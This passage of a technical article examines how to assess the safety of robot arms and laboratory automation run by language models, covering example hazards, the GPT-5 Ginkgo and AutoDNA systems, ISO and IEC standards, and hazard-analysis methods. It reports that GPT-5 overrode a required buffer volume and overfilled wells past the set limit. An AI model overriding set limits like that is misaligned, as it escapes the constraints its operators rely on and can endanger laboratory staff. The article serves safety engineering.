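# Safety evaluation and certification of robot arms and laboratory automation controlled by language models

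## How does a language model come to move a robot arm, and what does it mean to assure its safety?

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Over the past few years, researchers have connected them to laboratory equipment such as robot arms, heaters, measuring instruments, and liquid handlers, which draw up and dispense exact volumes. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into instructions, and other software and electronics turn those into movement. Some of these setups are self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. *AutoLabs* describes an early example, Coscientist (2023), in which a GPT-4 planner broke synthesis goals into steps, retrieved hardware documentation, and sent commands to liquid handlers and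 remotely operated laboratories.

Language models are attractive for controlling laboratory robots because the robots are slow to program. PNNL (2026), a United States national laboratory, reports that a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks refining an experiment before Big Kahuna, one of its robots, can conduct it. *What is an autonomous lab?*, a page by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that sells laboratory automation, describes the aim as programming at the level of scientific intent. A scientist would ask how an enzyme behaves across a set of conditions, without anyone having to program the movement of a pipette tip from position A1 to B3.

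Assuring the safety of such an installation means gathering reasons to believe that it will not hurt people or damage its surroundings, and setting them out so that someone else can check them. Engineers have long done this for industrial robots that repeat a fixed program. But a language model writes a new program for each request, or sometimes makes a new decision at each step, and the same request can produce different commands on different days.

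### The example cell

A robot cell is a robot arm together with its tools, the instruments it serves, its guards and its control system. In an invented cell, called the example cell here, an arm with six joints stands in the middle of a transparent enclosure. Its gripper carries microplates, which are plastic trays with 96 small wells each. A liquid handler is to the arm's left, a heater that reaches 95 °C is to its right, and a plate reader is behind it. The plate reader measures how much light the contents of each well absorb. The enclosure has one door, with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the door.

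Among harmless buffers, the liquid handler holds a bottle of hydrochloric acid, which stops reactions, and a bottle of bleach (sodium hypochlorite solution), which disinfects used plates. The two must never meet, because together they release chlorine, a gas that injures the lungs:

NaOCl + 2 HCl → NaCl + H₂O + Cl₂

Acid and bleach can drain into the same waste container. Emptying either one into it is routine, but emptying one after the other is dangerous, even though neither command looks wrong on its own.

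Three groups of people are exposed in different ways. A technician refills tips, plates and bottles twice a day and clears jams, putting both hands where the arm moves at other times. Colleagues at nearby benches breathe the same air. The scientist who types the requests sits in an office and may never look into the cell.

### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose the scientist types "heat plate 7 at 60 °C for ten minutes, stop the reaction with acid, and read the absorbance". The model first writes a plan, which is only text and moves nothing. To act on the plan, it can call a tool by writing a line in an agreed format, such as `move_plate(plate=7, to="heater")`. An ordinary program that monitors the model's output recognises the line and runs the function of that name. Alternatively, the model can write a whole script of such lines for a computer to run afterwards.

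The command then goes to the driver, the software that translates general commands into ones a particular device accepts. For the heater, the driver may send a short code down a serial cable. For the arm, it converts "to the heater" into a list of positions that an engineer recorded when installing the cell. If someone has since moved the heater three centimetres, the arm hits the housing even though the model's command is correct.

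The motion controller takes the positions and computes where each joint should be at every moment along the path. Many times a second, it compares the measured joint angles with the intended ones and adjusts the current to the motors. It has no information about what the plate contains. It also runs far faster than the language model, which commonly takes a second or more to reply. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels at least half a metre, so something lower in the control chain than the model has to stop the arm when the technician's hand is in the way.

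Sensors then report back, but they capture only part of what happened. The heater can confirm that it has reached 60 °C whether or not a plate is on it. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups as parts of a "reality gap" in biological experiments. Faults that the system detects are easier to handle. Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that at the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

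An error can enter at any of these steps and go unnoticed in the rest. Jiang (2026) tests the whole conversion in ProtoPilot, a system of several cooperating models. The evaluation used 294 tasks built from 98 reference protocols, scored with expert rubrics, checks of whether a device could accept the commands, and real experiments. A protocol that reads well to a biologist may satisfy the rubrics but still fail the other two tests.

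### Three ways to put the model in charge

How much a reviewer can check in advance depends on when the model does its work.

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes the complete script of commands before anything moves and has no role in running it. A person can therefore read the script beforehand, a program can search it for forbidden combinations, and a simulator can run it. These checks don't establish whether actual conditions will match the script's assumptions when it runs. A script for the example cell may assume that the waste container is empty. If the container still holds yesterday's bleach, the script will run anyway, because nothing revises the commands during the run.

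An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results. It can detect that the plate is missing and stop. But the sequence of commands does not exist until the agent produces it, and there are too many possible sequences to test them all. With 20 available commands and ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, even before counting different temperatures and volumes. The reviewer therefore has to check the limits of each tool, and each command has to be checked when the agent issues it, taking into account what happened before. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes such a system by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents read the status of instruments and operate the equipment directly.

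A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It outputs numbers several times a second, typically small displacements and rotations of the gripper. A filter for forbidden steps doesn't work on this output because it contains no named steps such as "add acid". It can be checked only physically (speed, force, the space the arm may enter) or statistically, from many trials of the same task. The advantage of such a model is that it can cope with objects that nobody placed at a recorded position. In a laboratory, an agent might well call one as a tool, for instance to pick up a fallen tube, and the cell would then need both a filter on the agent's steps and physical or statistical checks on the arm's movements.

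Two recent systems give a better idea of how laboratories combine these pieces. Neither uses a vision-language-action model.

### GPT-5 and the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (5 February 2026) reported that GPT-5, working through Ginkgo's remotely operated laboratory in Boston, had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis by 40%. This common process makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of cell contents, DNA and chemicals. The recipe has dozens of possible ingredients that affect one another, so it suits a machine that can try thousands of mixtures.

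Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each holding 78 different mixtures in four copies plus standards and controls. GPT-5 delivered each design as a data file, and a schema, a set of rules in code, checked the file for layout, controls, copies, reagent availability and allowed volumes. Custom software then turned the accepted design into a run of Catalyst, Ginkgo's control program, which directed a row of carts. Each cart carries one instrument and a six-axis arm that moves plates on and off the instrument, and a track carries the plates between carts.

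Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that moved an arm, and GPT-5 only filled in the recipe. Smith and colleagues say they chose this arrangement to keep the designs within a "predefined operational envelope" and so that the model would not have to debug machine protocols. This is a narrow version of the script arrangement, and it gives the model less control than the word "autonomous" usually suggests. The model could not have caused most of the possible mechanical failures.

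Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 distinct mixtures. The whole project reached 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Headlines called these "36,000 experiments", though each was one recipe in a few wells. The best recipe made a gram of the test protein for $422, compared with $698 in the earlier benchmark.

In between, people prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed, and improved the DNA and the cell extract. After staff read in the model's notes that copies of the same mixture differed by more than 40%, they diluted some stock solutions and changed others that were forming solids, and the median variation within a plate fell to 17%. People also decided what data the model received about its experiments. The team gave it protein yields in the first three rounds, but passed on liquid-handling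 errors and actual incubation times only from the fourth. In busy periods, incubation ran to 30 hours instead of the intended 20.

Two of the 480 plates were badly designed. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a base buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded the 20 microlitres allowed per well. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI as saying that the model, when given new reagents, "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". In the other plate, a line of the model's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and every well received only glucose and ribose.

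Smith and colleagues take two faulty plates in 480 as a sign that such errors are rare. That rate, about 0.4%, is for the model and the schema together. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the check, and it does not say how many of those failures would have mattered. Both faulty plates had passed the check, and people found the faults only after the robots had run them. A well of sugar put nobody at risk, but the same gap in the rules would let through an overfilled well of acid on its way to the heater in the example cell, which could injure someone.

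### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses language models for much more of the chain. It makes, copies and sequences DNA, and its results appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. The preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describes six agents. Four plan the chemistry, search the literature, propose improvements and keep track of reagents. A fifth writes the control code, and a sixth schedules and runs it and reports the results.

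The driver layer is unusual because the agent that writes code also builds this layer. It reads the instruments' manuals and turns what each machine can do into "atomic services", small functions described in plain language. A thermal cycler, a programmable heating block, gets two of them, one that sets the temperature and one that starts the run. The agent needed these functions to produce working programs; without them it produced only pseudocode that no instrument could run. They are also one more thing to assure. In an ordinary cell, an engineer writes the driver and tests it once. Here a model has derived the translation layer from documentation, and if it misread a temperature limit, the error would affect every later program.

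Wu and colleagues report that the agent added a command for the arm to close the tubes before heating, although nobody had told it to. The agent also found that its own program lacked a transfer step and would have heated and measured empty wells. These are two favorable anecdotes, however, and the preprint gives no count of the errors the agent missed. The same agent also wrote and checked the code. In the published version, the execution and scheduling system checks programs and tracks the state of the instruments, according to 江 (2026) in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for China Science Daily.

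AutoDNA falls between the script and the agent arrangements, because its agents write programs but can also change them during a run. In one test, three users sent in requests at the same time and two experiments needed the heater. The system paused while the coding agent rewrote the procedure for a thermal cycler that was free, which saved 168.8 minutes compared with queuing. A review of the original program would not have covered the experiment that took place. The two machines may be equivalent for warming a tube, but they can differ in lid, capacity and top temperature, so they may not be equivalent for a hazard analysis.

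The main demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back. In the preprint, the data were a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking, spread over 78 short strands. The cycle took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, or roughly one step a minute for almost a week. No person could usefully approve each one. But the agents did not make a fresh decision at every step, because for the synthesis they retrieved a procedure they had worked out earlier. The published version reports a larger run of 11,382 operations, with the data recovered correctly.

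Here too, people restocked reagents and consumables and maintained the equipment. 中村 (2026) notes this in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, an article for the Japanese site WirelessWire News, and adds that the result concerns particular experiments on equipment prepared for them.

The run provides little evidence about safety. The preprint measures yield, time and use of instruments, but contains no figures on collisions, spills or near misses. Even if all 11,382 operations were independent and none did any harm, the usual upper bound for zero events in *n* trials is 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 1 in 3,800 per operation. At that rate, runs of the same length would average three harmful events each.

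### Hazard, risk and the words for evidence

Engineers who assess machines use the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" in a narrow sense. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot plate, or acid and bleach on the same deck. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Putting a language model in charge of the example cell changes the hazards and their severity little, but it does change the probability of harm and how well anyone can estimate it. If a fixed program never sends both liquids to the waste container, an engineer can show once that chlorine will form only after a human mistake, such as a technician swapping two bottles. When a model writes each sequence, the probability depends on what people ask for and what the model writes, and it may change when the supplier updates the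 model. Separate waste containers would prevent chlorine from forming this way whichever program ran.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in real use. Programmers use "validation" more loosely. What OpenAI calls "strict programmatic validation" is a verification step in safety engineering terms, because the schema compared each design with rules in code. The overfilled plate passed because of a gap in those rules, which the team discovered by running the plate. For the example cell, verification might show that the software refuses every command to heat above 95 °C. Testing against the specification cannot show whether 95 °C is a safe limit for the solvents that scientists actually bring, which is a question for validation.

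Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product or system meets stated requirements, and it covers only what that body examined. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the example cell, it would have to name the arm, the liquids, the technician's tasks and the version of the model, then argue from tests and design that chlorine release, crushing and burns are unlikely enough. A certificate for the arm could be part of the evidence, but it would not cover the hazards of bleach.

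All these terms concern operational safety, meaning protection from harm by the installation while people use it as intended or make ordinary mistakes. Misuse is a separate matter, because someone could use a perfectly guarded robot cell to make something dangerous without endangering anyone in the room. OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity.

The scientific validity of results is separate from safety. The A-Lab team reported in 2023 that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Sisson relates that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper later received a correction. No one was hurt, and a safety engineer would have had no objection. A cell can also make a flawless measurement while the room fills with chlorine. But validity affects safety when the cell uses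 its own data to decide what to do next. An inventory error that mixes up two bottles of buffer spoils an experiment, but if one of the bottles holds bleach, the same error can lead the cell to add bleach to acid.

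## What do the safety standards for robots and laboratory equipment already require?

Builders of the example cell can draw on decades of safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards for machines and robots, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes those for electrical laboratory equipment. The standards are voluntary, though laws can give them legal effect.

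ISO 12100 sets out how to assess and reduce risk on any machine, and ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of any machine's safety-related controls. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots specifically and takes precedence where it differs from these general standards.

### The order of risk reduction in ISO 12100

Under ISO 12100, a designer first writes down the machine's limits: its purpose, users, location and expected lifespan. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each one and decides whether to reduce it. If so, the designer applies the risk-reduction measures in a fixed order.

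Safe design comes first, because it removes or reduces the hazard. In the example cell, separate waste containers for acid and bleach would count as safe design, as would a disinfectant that does not react with acid. Protective measures, such as the enclosure, the door switch and an extraction fan, deal with whatever hazard remains. Information for users comes last, in the form of labels, manuals and training.

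Each step depends on more things going right than the one before it. Separate waste containers still work during a power cut or when the technician is tired. A door switch has to work at the moment someone opens the door, and a label helps only if a person reads it and acts on it. A designer therefore can't use a label in place of a practicable guard. After each measure, the designer repeats the assessment, because the measure may have created a new hazard. For example, a tight lid on the waste container keeps fumes in but can let pressure build up.

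ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) follows the same order, listing its subjects as inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use.

ISO 12100, published in 2010, has no category for instructions to a language model. A prompt telling the model never to drain bleach after acid most resembles a warning label, except that it is addressed to part of the machine's control chain instead of a person. By the standard's logic, designers should first provide separate containers for the two chemicals, and the prompt should not replace them.

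### ISO 10218: the arm and the finished application

ISO 10218 has two parts because the same arm can do very different work. Part 1 is mainly for arm makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. A bare arm has no gripper, no load and no task, so its maker can't assess most of the risks of using it.

Part 2 is mainly for integrators, who build the arm into a working application. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines a robot application as a machine comprising the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. Its introduction contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The standard counts laboratories as industrial environments, and a note adds that laboratory automation is not a medical use, which would be out of scope. A university group that buys an arm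 and bolts it to a bench beside a heater is therefore doing an integrator's job.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and was meant to make implied requirements explicit. For example, Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the older Part 2 covered robot systems with their tools, but readers had to infer that this included the parts, the intended use and the safeguarding, all of which the new edition names. The new edition also includes guidance on grippers and on stations where people load and unload by hand, which matters for laboratory technicians who refill pipette tips.

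The revision also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people, including three techniques. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it gentle. The new standard does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that engineers can validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot on its own, so a laboratory cannot treat an arm as collaborative just because its supplier advertises it as a "cobot".

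Both parts now include requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. These are relevant to a cell that receives commands over a network from a model on another company's servers, because an intruder who can change a speed limit can undo the protection that depends on it.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes Class I as very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and Class II as all other robots. Part 1 includes a method for measuring the maximum force of a Class I arm. Some small plate-carrying arms may qualify as Class I, but the classification depends on the arm's force, regardless of what the plates contain.

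### What a performance level measures

A safety function is a control system function, such as stopping the arm when the door opens, whose failure could immediately increase risk. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from a to e by their average probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves someone exposed to a hazard, as when the door opens and the arm keeps moving. A broken switch that stops the arm unnecessarily does not count as a dangerous failure.

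| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years of continuous running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

Engineers can't test a door switch for a thousand years, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of the components, the share of faults the system detects itself, and the structure of the circuit. ISO 13849-1 sorts these structures into categories. In category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels. The door of the example cell would then have two contacts, each able to cut power to the motors if the other had welded shut.

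The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gives level d for the example cell if the arm could crush a finger permanently (serious injury), the technician reaches in twice a day (infrequent exposure), and a hand between the gripper and heater could not escape in time.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d and category 3 for safety functions in general. The 2025 edition lists the functions and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions quotes the list as giving level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop, which a device such as the door switch triggers. Level d also applies to the function that limits the arm to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop can probably have a lower level because it is a backup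 that a person presses after something else has gone wrong.

IBF Solutions calls the annex with this list informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, which means that anyone who claims compliance must follow it. Either way, a designer may depart from a default level after a more thorough risk assessment, which requires more paperwork.

These grades hold whoever wrote the program. If the door stop meets level d, it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, whether an engineer or a language model planned the movement that it interrupts. But the grade describes only the door stop. The model could choose the wrong reagent every day without changing it. (ISO and IEC discuss artificial intelligence inside safety functions in a separate technical report, TR 5469.)

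### How far away the technician has to be

Suppose the laboratory removes the enclosure so that the technician can walk up to the bench, and installs a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches. The scanner has to trigger the stop while the person is still too far away to reach the moving arm. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the minimum distance, which in simplified notation is:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

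v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the scanner and controls take to react, T_s is the time the arm takes to stop, and B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C allows for how far someone can reach into the scanner's field before the scanner detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. The 2025 edition covers separation distance in a separate annex.

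For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second while an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it starts to brake.
- While braking, it covers at most 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m, or half of that if it slows down evenly.

Without C and Z, the sum is 0.84 m. C can be larger than the other terms combined. For a flat scanner field, ISO 13855:2010, which Part 2 cites, sets C at 1.2 m minus 0.4 times the height of the field, with a minimum of 0.85 m. For a scanner 25 cm above the floor, C is 1.1 m, because the scanner detects a person's shins and their hands may be well ahead of them. The technician therefore has to be at least 1.94 m away, plus a margin for Z, when the scanner triggers the stop. In a crowded laboratory, the arm could stop whenever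 someone walks past, which is a good reason to keep the enclosure.

Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second, with the same stopping time, shortens the required separation distance by only 0.10 m, because most of that distance comes from the person's walking and reach. Delay matters much more. If the stop command had to wait one second for a reply from a language model, the person would move another 1.6 m and the robot another 0.5 m, closing the gap by 2.1 m.

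An arm usually takes longer to stop when it moves faster, reaches further or carries more. If the model had the arm fetch a full reagent bottle instead of a plate and the stop took 0.4 seconds, the distance would grow by another 0.21 m. When a cell runs a fixed program, the integrator can measure the stopping time for that program. When a model writes the programs, the integrator has to use the worst-case stopping time under the limits set in the controller.

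### Limits for contact

Under power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but the standard limits the force and pressure of the contact. IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact from transient contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a hand between the gripper and the heater. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move. Broad, padded surfaces usually reach the force limit first, while edges and points usually reach the pressure limit first.

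ISO/TS 15066 set the force limit for a clamped hand at 140 newtons, and the pressure limit at 190 newtons per square centimetre for the most sensitive spot it listed on the hand. It allowed twice the force and pressure for transient contact. The pressure limits came from experiments that recorded when volunteers began to feel pain. The 2025 edition has its limits in an informative annex, so they are guidance.

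A gripper pad of one square centimetre that presses with 100 newtons stays below both the force limit and the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimetre. A pipette tip on the same arm, with a blunt end of one square millimetre, reaches the pressure limit at 190 × 0.01 = 1.9 newtons, about one seventieth of the force limit. An application that passes with one tool can therefore fail with another on the same arm.

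Testers check such an application by pressing a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film between the arm and a hard surface at the places where contact is likely, based on the arm's planned paths. If a language model can send the arm along new paths, a hand may get caught in a spot nobody tested. The integrator can either restrict the model to tested paths or test the worst spot the arm can reach. A vision-language-action model doesn't output named destinations, so the integrator has only the second option.

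### The IEC 61010 series for laboratory equipment

The liquid handler, the heater and the plate reader fall under a different family of standards. The general part is IEC's *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (IEC 61010-1, 2010). It covers hazards including electric shock, moving parts, fire, heat, fluids and escaping gases. Other parts add requirements for specific equipment, such as centrifuges, stirrers and heaters.

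IEC's Part 2-081 (2019) is the closest match for the example cell. It covers automatic and semi-automatic laboratory equipment, such as automatic pipetting machines, and applies to whole systems as well as single instruments. It adds biohazards and hazardous chemicals to the hazards in the general part.

Several of its additions are marking requirements. Where safety requires it, the manufacturer must mark each connector with the gas or liquid it is for, and equipment for biohazardous samples needs a warning symbol near the sampling area. These marks are meant for people, and an agent that sends a command to pump liquid through port 3 has the information marked there only if someone has also entered it in the driver or the inventory.

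Between 2016 and 2020, the series also had a part on machinery hazards, IEC's Part 2-120 (2016). It required that dangerous parts not start moving while a person was within reach, and that people be unable to reach them while they moved. A barrier that opened without a tool needed an interlock that kept the equipment in a safe state while the barrier was open. If people could not avoid being near the moving parts, the operator had to see the movement and keep a control pressed for it to continue. The standard also presumed that a person could avoid anything slower than 33 millimetres per second, about a fifteenth of the speed of an arm moving at half a metre per second, provided nothing else stood in the way.

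IEC withdrew Part 2-120 on 30 April 2020, and its contents may be moving into the general part, IEC 61010-1. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2025), a draft revision of the general part, omits Part 2-120 from its list of companion parts but adds six of the references Part 2-120 had introduced, including ISO 13849-1. It also repeats the withdrawn part's definition of service personnel word for word. IEC's *Amendment 2* project record shows that the amendment reached the final-draft stage in February 2026. Until it takes effect, a laboratory that wants detailed requirements for a moving arm will find more in ISO 10218.

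The draft excludes cybersecurity and refers readers to another series, IEC 62443. The network connection shared by the arm and the liquid handler may therefore have to meet a cybersecurity requirement at the arm but none under the liquid handler's own safety standard.

### Where the two families meet

After the liquid handler adds acid to plate 7, Part 2-081, which covers hazardous chemicals, applies for as long as the plate stays inside the handler. The part on equipment for heating materials applies once the plate is inside the heater. While the arm carries the open plate of acid across the cell from one to the other, the plate is outside both machines.

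Part 2-081 excludes "handling or manipulation of material outside the equipment" and leaves it to other committees. ISO 10218-2 covers the arm, the gripper and the movement, but it excludes hazards from loads that could be dangerous by nature, such as acids and bases. As a result, neither standard has specific requirements that cover the hazards of an acid while a robot arm moves it outside the equipment. ISO 10218-2 also excludes the hazards of processing any material, of potentially explosive environments and of uses with hygienic requirements.

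ISO 10218-2 has a clause headed "Hazardous substances", which takes up less than a page. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the standard, links the clause to a European requirement on emissions of hazardous materials. Given the exclusions in the standard's scope, the clause more likely concerns substances the machinery emits than substances in the laboratory plates it handles.

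Using both standards and analysing the transfer separately seems safer than treating the whole cell as one automatic laboratory system under Part 2-081. Treating it as one system might close the gap by placing the transfer inside the equipment, but it would also make the arm a component of a laboratory instrument, and the part of the IEC series written for machinery hazards no longer exists. ISO 12100 requires the transfer to be analysed anyway, because it has no exclusion for acids. The other two standards do have exclusions, so they give the designer no ready-made solutions.

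### Programs that nobody wrote in advance

None of these standards forbids a language model from composing tasks, but their basic terms are hard to apply unless someone has decided beforehand how the machine will be used.

ISO 12100 requires designers to consider intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft amendment to IEC 61010-1 defines such misuse as use the supplier did not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", and ISO 12100 has nearly the same definition. A vague request from a scientist fits this definition, but a strange command from the model does not, because the model is not a human user. The cautious solution is to treat the model as part of the machine, so that every command it can issue is part of the machine's operation and needs to be safe.

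In ISO 10218-2, the task program is part of the robot application, and the introduction lists programs among the things that affect risk. On a strict reading, each new script from the model changes the application, but no laboratory could repeat the whole assessment for every plate. The tables of contents of both parts of ISO 10218 have headings on programming, operating modes and commissioning, but none on artificial intelligence or programs generated during operation. The clauses may still cover these topics, since headings are weak evidence of what the clauses contain.

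An integrator can still make the task manageable by assessing a range of programs at once. For the example cell, the range might be moves between recorded positions at no more than half a metre per second, with nothing heavier than a plate in the gripper. The integrator then has to show that the controller rejects any program outside that range. Ginkgo's laboratory was easier to assess in this respect because GPT-5 supplied only recipes. AutoDNA's agents rewrote a procedure during a run, so the range would have to include every machine they could switch to.

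Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on the settings of the safety functions, the payload, and the tool centre point, which the controller uses to locate the end of the tool. Many arms estimate contact force by comparing the motors' effort with the effort the declared payload should require. If the driver lets the language model call a function such as `set_payload`, a wrong value could make the arm slower to detect that it is pressing on a hand. Integrators should leave such functions out of the list the model can call.

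The software rules in ISO 13849-1 cover only software that performs safety functions. They don't apply to a model that only plans experiments, as long as no safety function depends on its output. If the laboratory relies on the model to refuse to add bleach after acid, the model is performing a safety function without having a performance level.

The IEC series is also written for planned use. The withdrawn Part 2-120 defined an operating cycle as the complete stages of a process in "a specified sequence". The draft amendment defines normal use as operation according to the instructions or for the obvious intended purpose. A general-purpose liquid handler controlled by an agent has no specified sequence, and its purpose is hard to define beyond doing whatever the scientist asks.

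### What a contact-safe arm can still do

The arm in the example cell could satisfy all the requirements for contact and still spill acid. A 96-well plate with 0.2 millilitres in each well holds about 19 millilitres, which could spill if the gripper drops the plate onto the bench, regardless of the arm's force.

The protective stop can itself cause a spill. An arm that stops from half a metre per second in 0.3 seconds decelerates at about 1.7 metres per second squared, which tilts a liquid's surface by roughly ten degrees. In a narrow well, the liquid climbs the wall by about half a millimetre. In an open trough eight centimetres long, it rises almost seven millimetres at one end, even without sloshing. A faster stop lets the technician stand closer but tilts the liquid more. The remedy is to design against spills, for example by putting a lid on every container the arm carries.

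Contamination can also happen without force. The arm can carry a dripping plate over an open one, or the model can have the liquid handler reuse a tip. This ruins the data even when the liquids are harmless buffers, and when the samples are infectious, it can leave live material on a surface that the technician touches without gloves.

The heater adds a hazard that depends on the chemical. A limit of 95 °C is reasonable for water-based samples, but ethanol boils at 78 °C. A model could set the heater to 90 °C for an ethanol sample, which is within the device's limit, and fill the enclosure with flammable vapour.

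Suppose the shared waste container holds 100 millilitres of 5% bleach and the liquid handler adds enough acid to react with all of it. The bleach contains about 0.067 moles of sodium hypochlorite, which would produce the same number of moles of chlorine gas, or about 1.6 litres. Spread evenly through a room of 50 cubic metres, that is 32 parts per million. NIOSH, the United States institute for research on workplace safety, treats 10 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health. In practice, some chlorine would stay in the liquid and ventilation would remove some of the rest, but concentrations would be far higher near the container.

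The IEC series requires equipment to remain safe in a "single fault condition", for instance when one protective device is defective. The chlorine, however, forms without any fault. The valves open when they should, the pumps deliver the right volumes, the door is shut, and the arm may not be moving.

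## How is a hazard analysis done when a language model gives the commands?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. It has to find breakdowns and also accidents in which nothing breaks, such as the chlorine release. ISO 12100 requires a hazard analysis but lets the designer choose the method, and that choice affects which accidents the analyst is likely to notice.

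### Failures, deviations and commands

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system and asks how each one can fail. For the example cell, one row might describe a gripper pad that wears smooth, so that a plate slips and acid spills on the bench. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. If the spill scores 7, 4 and 6, the product is 168. The chlorine doesn't appear in such a list because no part fails. An analyst could add "language model" as a part and "wrong command" as its failure, but that row would cover nearly everything the model could do wrong, and nobody would know what frequency to enter.

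A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the intended process. A team takes each quantity, such as a flow or a temperature, and asks what happens if it deviates, using guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as". "More temperature" at the heater leads to boiling ethanol. "As well as" at the waste line leads to bleach on top of acid, so a competent team would find that chlorine gas could form. But HAZOP defines deviations relative to an intended procedure, and in a cell where a model writes a new procedure for each request, the team has no fixed one to start from.

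In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts by asking which commands would be unsafe and in which contexts, whether or not anything has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) shows why this is needed with the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed. Such signals were normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

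Much like the lander's software, a language model that drains bleach into acid left from the previous day has done what it was built to do, which is to produce a plausible next command. An inspection of the cell's parts would find no defect. Methods based on failures also need a probability for each failure. Leveson and Thomas point out that such probabilities only make sense if failures occur at random, which is a reasonable assumption for a worn bearing but not for software.

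The STPA Handbook also claims that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent confirmation, because Leveson, a co-author of the handbook, created the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. STPA does not estimate how often a model will issue an unsafe command, so the designer needs other evidence for the probability part of a risk assessment. FMEA remains the better method for parts such as the door switch.

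### Losses, hazards and a control diagram

STPA has four steps. The analyst states what to prevent, draws the control loops, finds the unsafe commands, and works out why a controller might issue them.

The first step begins with losses, meaning anything of value that the people concerned are not willing to lose. For the example cell, they are:

- L1: injury or illness
- L2: damage to equipment or the building
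- L3: loss of samples or data

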